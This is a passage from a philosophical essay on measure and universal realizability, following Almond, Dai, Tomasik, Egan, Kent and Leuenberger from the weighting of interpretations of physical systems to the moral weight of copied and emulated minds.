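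Almond's essay on low-level languages, which two readers brought up in the thread, contains a proposal that might help. He wanted a language as free as possible from bias towards particular uses, and he proposed comparing two languages directly, without reference to a third language, hardware or physics, to see which came closer to containing no information. He was writing about Occam's razor, and his comments do not apply the idea to minds, but a measure based on finding algorithms needs something like it.

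Neither reader was persuaded. timtyler thought the essay had some merits but was less sure than Almond that such a language is the best one for Occam's razor. The other reader, whose name no longer appears, said that "low level" just means far from how humans think. Almond replied that this was largely a semantic issue and that the need for such a language remained. The reader then objected to the goal itself, saying that Almond really wanted a language in which complicated things have long descriptions, and that this requires exchanging one prejudice for another. This criticism is stronger, because a language that gives short descriptions to things that really are simple has to be based on some view of what is simple.

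Dai eventually gave up on finding the right language. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he reposted two messages from 2007 explaining why he had moved away from UDASSA. There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal distribution, and he could not imagine what would justify choosing one as the objective standard.

Dai also came to think that he didn't need an objective measure. In his example, a mad scientist has uploaded you and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. You then say whether it landed on 0, and he supports your family if you are right. Across the ten equally likely outcomes there are 100 of you, and 91 are in the world where the die shows 0, so UDASSA puts the probability of 0 at 0.91. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer helps his family in nine outcomes out of ten. He concluded that what matters is the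 measure of the outcomes you care about, and that this measure can be subjective, a record of how much you care. A commenter replied that 0.91 could still be the right expectation, since the scientist supports the family once per world, not once per copy. That seems correct, and it means the example doesn't refute Almond's claim about expectation. But it also means that Almond cannot give up an objective measure as easily as Dai did.

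### Tomasik's extra conditions

Tomasik arrived at a similar weighting, partly inspired by Almond's general approach, though he read the details of Almond's essay only after writing most of his own. He considers all the interpretations of a physical system at once and gives each a weight. He suggests 2^−K as one option, where K is the length of the shortest program that carries out the interpretation. Unlike Almond, he also gives weight to other features, chiefly whether the system would have done the right thing if circumstances had been different.

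The philosopher David Chalmers had raised this as an objection to Putnam. Suppose the traffic-light program includes a pedestrian button that nobody presses. A real traffic light would have responded if someone had pressed it. The wall's table covers only what actually happened, so it has no entry for a button press.

This condition causes trouble for the argument from the self-encrypting mind. However thoroughly the mind encrypts itself, the computer running it would still respond correctly to different inputs. The encryption steps make the mind harder to find, but they don't make the computer like the wall. Someone who follows Chalmers can say that the encrypted mind exists throughout and that the wall never contained one.

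Tomasik thinks the condition shouldn't be absolute, however. He imagines a conscious program running on one particular input. A programmer hard-codes the input's values, then deletes every branch that this run doesn't use. The program still performs almost the same operations, but it can no longer handle a different input. It would be strange if deleting unused code made it less conscious. The programmer could also delete the branches one at a time, which brings back Almond's question about where to put the cut-off. So Tomasik treats a system's ability to handle other inputs as one of several considerations that raise or lower the weight of an interpretation.

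Tomasik's weights don't mean quite what Almond's do. Tomasik thinks that only physics is fundamental and that people attribute minds to physical systems, much as they decide what to call a table. He can therefore leave the choice of language, and the importance of each condition, partly to judgement. Almond wanted to use measure to work out which computer you should expect to be on. Judgement is a poor basis for that, because two people who weighed the conditions differently would arrive at different odds.

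## If every interpretation is real: the later parts and moral value

In steven0461's thread, Almond said that he would have to apply his view to everything, not only to minds, or else be "some kind of weird dualist". A dualist thinks minds are a different kind of thing from ordinary matter. Suppose one finding algorithm extracts a mind from Searle's wall and another extracts a teapot. If the mind is real and the teapot is only a description, minds come into existence by a rule that applies to nothing else. Almond preferred to say that both are real.

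His comments only outline the wider view. He wrote them before publishing Parts 4 to 7 and may have revised any of the steps below.

### A world made from nothing

Almond began with the claim that every interpretation of an object, or of part of an object, exists as an object in its own right, as long as some algorithm could in principle produce it. He then pointed out that an algorithm can extract an object from very little data, and that some algorithms need none. A program that prints the digits of pi takes no input, and neither would one that computed the whole history of a simple universe. In Almond's view, whatever such programs describe would exist too, as "abstractions of nothing", and other algorithms could extract further objects from those. So there would be objects even if there were nothing except logic. If physical existence just means being an abstraction of some object, or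 of nothing, then a physical reality has to exist.

loqi didn't follow the last step, and asked whether any definition of physical existence would have the same result. Most would not, since defining a unicorn does not supply one. Almond's definition is unusual because something meets it even if you start with nothing. But someone who thinks that a program nobody runs describes a merely possible universe will reject the definition. They can agree that the abstraction exists in the way the number seven does, and still ask what makes it physical. Almond's best reply would be to go back to the wall. Anyone who accepts that interpreting a wall yields real minds has to say how much wall is necessary, and there is no obvious place to stop.

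The wider view also makes the wall less important. If one program produces a universe from nothing and a second extracts a mind from a wall in that universe, a programmer could combine them into one that produces the mind from nothing. Almond can now agree with SilasBarta's complaint that the interpreter does all the work of producing the mind. Physical objects still affect measure, because a program that computes a universe and locates a brain in it may need far fewer bits than one that writes out the mind directly.

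Part 7 is titled "Convergence on the Mathematical Universe". "Mathematical Universe" is the physicist Max Tegmark's name for his hypothesis that the physical world is an abstract mathematical structure. Almond knew some of Tegmark's work and found Tegmark's argument about why space has three dimensions more convincing than his own. The title doesn't show whether Almond accepted the hypothesis or changed it.

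### Egan's dust

loqi asked Almond about the "dust hypothesis" in *Permutation City*, a 1994 science fiction novel by Greg Egan. In the novel, Paul Durham runs a software Copy of himself out of order. The computer jumps the Copy's mental state ahead by ten seconds and then computes the states in between backwards. Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, explains that he wanted to dramatise the idea that the arrangement of these states in time or space makes no difference to the Copy's experience. If so, a mind could consist of events scattered anywhere, like dust.

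Egan admits that a computer almost certainly couldn't skip ten seconds of a brain simulation. But it could first compute the intermediate states in an encoding too obscure to read, which is very like Almond's self-encrypting mind. Neither version of the experiment would prove anything, because the Copy's starting state determines what it will remember afterwards, however the computer calculates the later states.

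Almond told loqi that his own argument supported something a bit like Egan's dust hypothesis, but without needing a universe to scramble. He also thought that Egan's characters would lose a huge amount of measure, although they would feel no different afterward. In a comment on quantum suicide, Almond said that finding yourself in a low-probability moment should surprise you as much as an ordinary stroke of luck would. By that reasoning, a character who woke up in the dust should be astonished to be there.

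Egan does not take the theory very seriously, because our universe is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contains lasting observers were real, those observers would find themselves surrounded by chaos billions of times more often than by uniform laws. Measure offers a way out, though Almond did not work it out in the thread. Suppose that a lawful universe takes L bits to describe. A chaotic variant needs the same L bits, another c bits of instructions for breaking the laws, and n bits to spell out what happens instead. There are 2^n such variants, so under the 2^−L rule their combined weight is:

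2^n × 2^−(L + c + n) = 2^−(L + c)

The n cancels out, so the chaotic variants gain nothing from being so numerous. The lawful universe outweighs all of them together by a factor of 2^c, which is about a million if c is 20. But c depends on the programming language, and in a language that could express exceptions in very little code, the advantage would almost disappear.

loqi had a more basic doubt: "I still don't see where you get statistics out of universal realizability." Almond had said that measure supplied them. But measure doesn't follow from universal realizability, which tells us only that all the interpretations are available and is equally compatible with a rule that favours chaos. The probabilities come entirely from the weighting, which is an extra postulate in a theory that was supposed to have very few.

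loqi also suggested that if observers are themselves computations, they can only interpret systems that they share some information with, so not every interpretation is open to every observer. Almond could keep the interpretations universal by counting all possible algorithms, but he didn't say why an observer's expectations should depend on algorithms that no observer could use.

### From measure to moral weight

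On LessWrong, Almond wrote much more about probability than about value. He came closest to the moral question in a comment about stopping a simulation. If reality is very large, someone far away might happen to start a simulation that picks up exactly where the stopped one left off. Almond asked, "Has that person averted the harm?", but didn't answer. On his wider view, the continuation is certain to exist, because some algorithm finds it.

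The following argument about moral weight is a reconstruction. If every possible mind exists, nobody can create or destroy one. Building a computer to run a happy mind only makes that mind easier to find, and switching the computer off makes it harder to find. If it is still good to run happy minds and wrong to run tortured ones, the reason must be that these acts change the minds' measure. A mind's moral weight would then depend on its measure.

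People's choices can affect a mind's measure, even though the set of possible algorithms is always the same. If the builder had chosen differently, the mind would still have existed, but it would have been harder to find.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about modal realism, David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, discusses an objection, which Lewis attributed to Robert Adams, that under modal realism failing to do good doesn't matter because a counterpart of yours in another world will do it. Cresswell replies that a statement about what someone ought to do can be true in a world before anyone has decided what worlds are. Someone who accepts Almond's cosmology could likewise say that she ought to help the person in front of her because of what is true here, whatever that person's measure.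 The reconstructed argument therefore shows only that something other than bare existence must matter, and measure is one candidate.

Readers similarly asked Egan why his characters bother to pursue their goals if the same events will happen to versions of them anyway. He answered that some people would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. This is a plausible account of how people would react, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep trying.

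Tomasik goes from weights to value explicitly. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, he takes the moral value of each computation that a physical system could be running, multiplies it by the weight of that interpretation, and adds up the results. The weights for one system sum to one. Suppose a machine has only two interpretations, a happy mind worth +10 with weight 0.9 and a miserable mind worth −50 with weight 0.1:

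value = (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −50) = 4

Tomasik points out that very simple computations, which have high weight and occur everywhere in physics, could matter more in total than all people and animals. He can avoid this uncomfortable consequence by giving each one a tiny value, or accept it, and he leaves both options open. Almond's measure starts as a guide to which mind you should expect to be, so he needs an argument that minds with lower measure also matter less. Tomasik doesn't need one, because his weights are moral judgements from the start.

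### Two equally happy minds

Almond gives the example of two equally happy minds, one with measure X and the other with measure 0.001X. Suppose you can give one of them an extra hour of the same happiness. If you might be either of them, you should want the hour to go to the first, since you are about 99.9 per cent likely to be that mind. Some people think the moral choice is the one you would make if you didn't know who you were, and on that view a mind's moral weight increases with its measure.

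On the other hand, both minds exist, and the hour would feel just as good to either. People normally give less weight to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm because probably nobody will suffer. But if someone hurts the low-measure mind, it certainly suffers, and by Almond's account it suffers as intensely as the other mind would.

The disagreement depends on what measure is. If the first mind has a thousand times as much experience, as a thousand separate people would, an hour there produces a thousand times as much happiness. Anyone who thinks happiness adds up should choose the first mind. If measure is only a guide to which mind you should expect to be, higher measure doesn't imply more happiness. Almond leaned towards the first reading when he said that a low-measure situation corresponds to "less" observers in some way, but he didn't explain what there would be less of.

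A practical argument also supports discounting. If every possible mind counts equally, there are infinitely many happy and miserable minds whatever anyone does, so no act changes the total. People need some discount to compare acts by adding up their effects on minds. But this shows only that a discount would be useful, and doesn't settle how steep it should be.

### Is a hundredth copy worth as much as the first?

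Dai tested a related intuition in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. The organisation that runs the 100 simulations of humanity is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one for certain (option A), or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all (option B). The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so the utilitarian organisation is indifferent. Dai prefers A, and guesses that most people would. He uses "identical copy immortality" for the intuition that extra copies add little value and that losing some of them matters little as long as one survives.

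If the machines are all alike, the expected measure is also the same in A and B. Someone who thinks moral weight is proportional to measure should therefore side with the organisation. A commenter attributed Dai's preference to risk aversion, but another pointed out that the risk aversion needs explaining too. People are cautious with money because their first hundred dollars are worth more to them than their last, but it isn't clear why the first copy should be worth more than the hundredth.

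Suppose that value grows with the square root of the number of copies. Option A is then worth 1 and B is worth 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, so Dai is right to prefer A. One commenter imagined that someone else is running another 50 copies and will certainly keep them going, and thought that indifference then looks more reasonable. The square-root rule supports this, since A is then worth about 7.14 and B about 7.12. Almond could accept such a rule for moral value and still say that each copy adds equally to how strongly you should expect to be in a simulation.

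The same commenter added an option C, in which the organisation turns off every server and spends the money on a good time. The commenter thought it would be absurd to be indifferent to C as well, even though some copies of our universe surely continue elsewhere. Almond's view gives him a reason to oppose C, because every mind survives it but with less measure. Dai noticed a problem with his own intuition here, which seems to imply that we shouldn't care much about dying if copies of us live on in other quantum branches or other possible worlds.

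The physicist Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, compares repeating one life with creating several different ones. In his example, Alice, Bob and others are 21 and terminally ill, with just enough time left to scan their brains. Programmers can emulate Alice's remaining life N times, identically, or emulate N different people once each. All the lives would be equally good, and none would affect anything outside the computer. Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another, but he finds it harder to say whether they should be different. He calls the view that N Alices are worth less than N different people "replication inferiority", and the view that they are worth no more than one Alice "replication futility".

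Replication futility conflicts with proportional moral weight, because N Alices on similar machines have N times the measure of one. Kent doesn't claim to have proved replication futility, and he observes that the usual reason for diminishing value doesn't apply, since people get tired of oranges but nobody in the experiment meets enough Alices to get tired of them. Still, he would be grateful for the promise of an extra year of life as an emulation, but at best mildly grateful for the promise of exact repeats of that year. He also finds it hard to believe that a universe with a billion identical Alices is as good as one with a billion different people.

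Almond had argued that ignoring copies makes trivial differences matter enormously. Kent avoids this problem for value by assuming that value changes smoothly. If one emulation briefly sees a pixel in a slightly different shade, the pair should be worth almost exactly as much as two perfect copies. So anyone who discounts exact copies should discount near copies almost as much. The drawback is that someone must define how similar two lives are. Kent worries that the discount might then apply to existing creatures with very similar lives, such as worker ants, and perhaps even to people.

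Kent also asks whether two agents could have the same experiences while one has a "thicker" consciousness, and therefore more ethical weight. This is very close to the idea that moral weight depends on measure. He reports no consensus even on whether the question makes sense.

### A philosopher with two doors

In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) thinks the question does make sense and that the answer counts against digital minds. In his thought experiment, a scientist scans a poor philosopher's brain and runs a simulation of him in a simulated room. The two versions talk by video and can't tell which of them is real. Each room has a red door and a blue one. Behind the red door, the real philosopher gets a large reward, but the simulated one dies under torture. Behind the blue door, the real philosopher stays poor and the simulated one ends painlessly.

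To work out the odds, Leuenberger looks for the shortest program that produces the structure of the philosopher's experience. The program has to compute the history of the universe, locate the mind, read the mind's computations from the physical events, and derive the experience from those computations. He expects the biological and digital cases to differ mainly in the third stage, reading the computations. In a brain, the movements of electric charge are fairly close to the activity of neurons. In a digital computer, the program must also work out how binary currents, under many layers of software, represent the shapes and voltages of virtual cells. If this takes δ more bits, the odds of being the biological version are 2^δ to 1. Only 20 more bits would make the odds about a million to one, and software is usually much more complex than that, so the philosopher takes the red door.

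The estimate of δ is doubtful. The simulator's code is part of the history of the universe, so the program could look it up instead of containing a copy, much as a finding algorithm could look up an encryption key in another galaxy. The program might then need far fewer extra bits than the length of the software, but it could still easily need more than 20, so the odds might remain heavily in favor of the brain.

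Leuenberger then moves from probabilities to amounts of consciousness. If a thousand people are in one place and ten in another, and you don't know where you are, you are a hundred times more likely to be in the first, which also contains a hundred times as much consciousness. He concludes that such probabilities reflect amounts of consciousness, and that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than a brain. A mind on hardware built to resemble neurons, or on a quantum computer, might be more conscious than a brain. If emulations have very little consciousness, uploading yourself would be a poor substitute for living on, and you would not have to worry about the ethics of having copies of yourself do your tedious work.

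But the example of the two places starts with a known number of people and derives the odds from it, so it doesn't show that the amount of consciousness differs whenever the odds do. For example, UDASSA gives more measure to a person beside a landmark, but hardly anyone would say that this person's broken leg matters more.

The two doors illustrate the problem. The simulated philosopher has the same memories as the original and reasons in the same way, so he also calculates that he is almost certainly the original and walks through the red door. The original collects the money, and the simulated philosopher dies under torture. With a difference of 20 bits, Leuenberger's view implies that this death contains about a millionth as much suffering as the same death would in a biological brain, although he would describe it in the same words.
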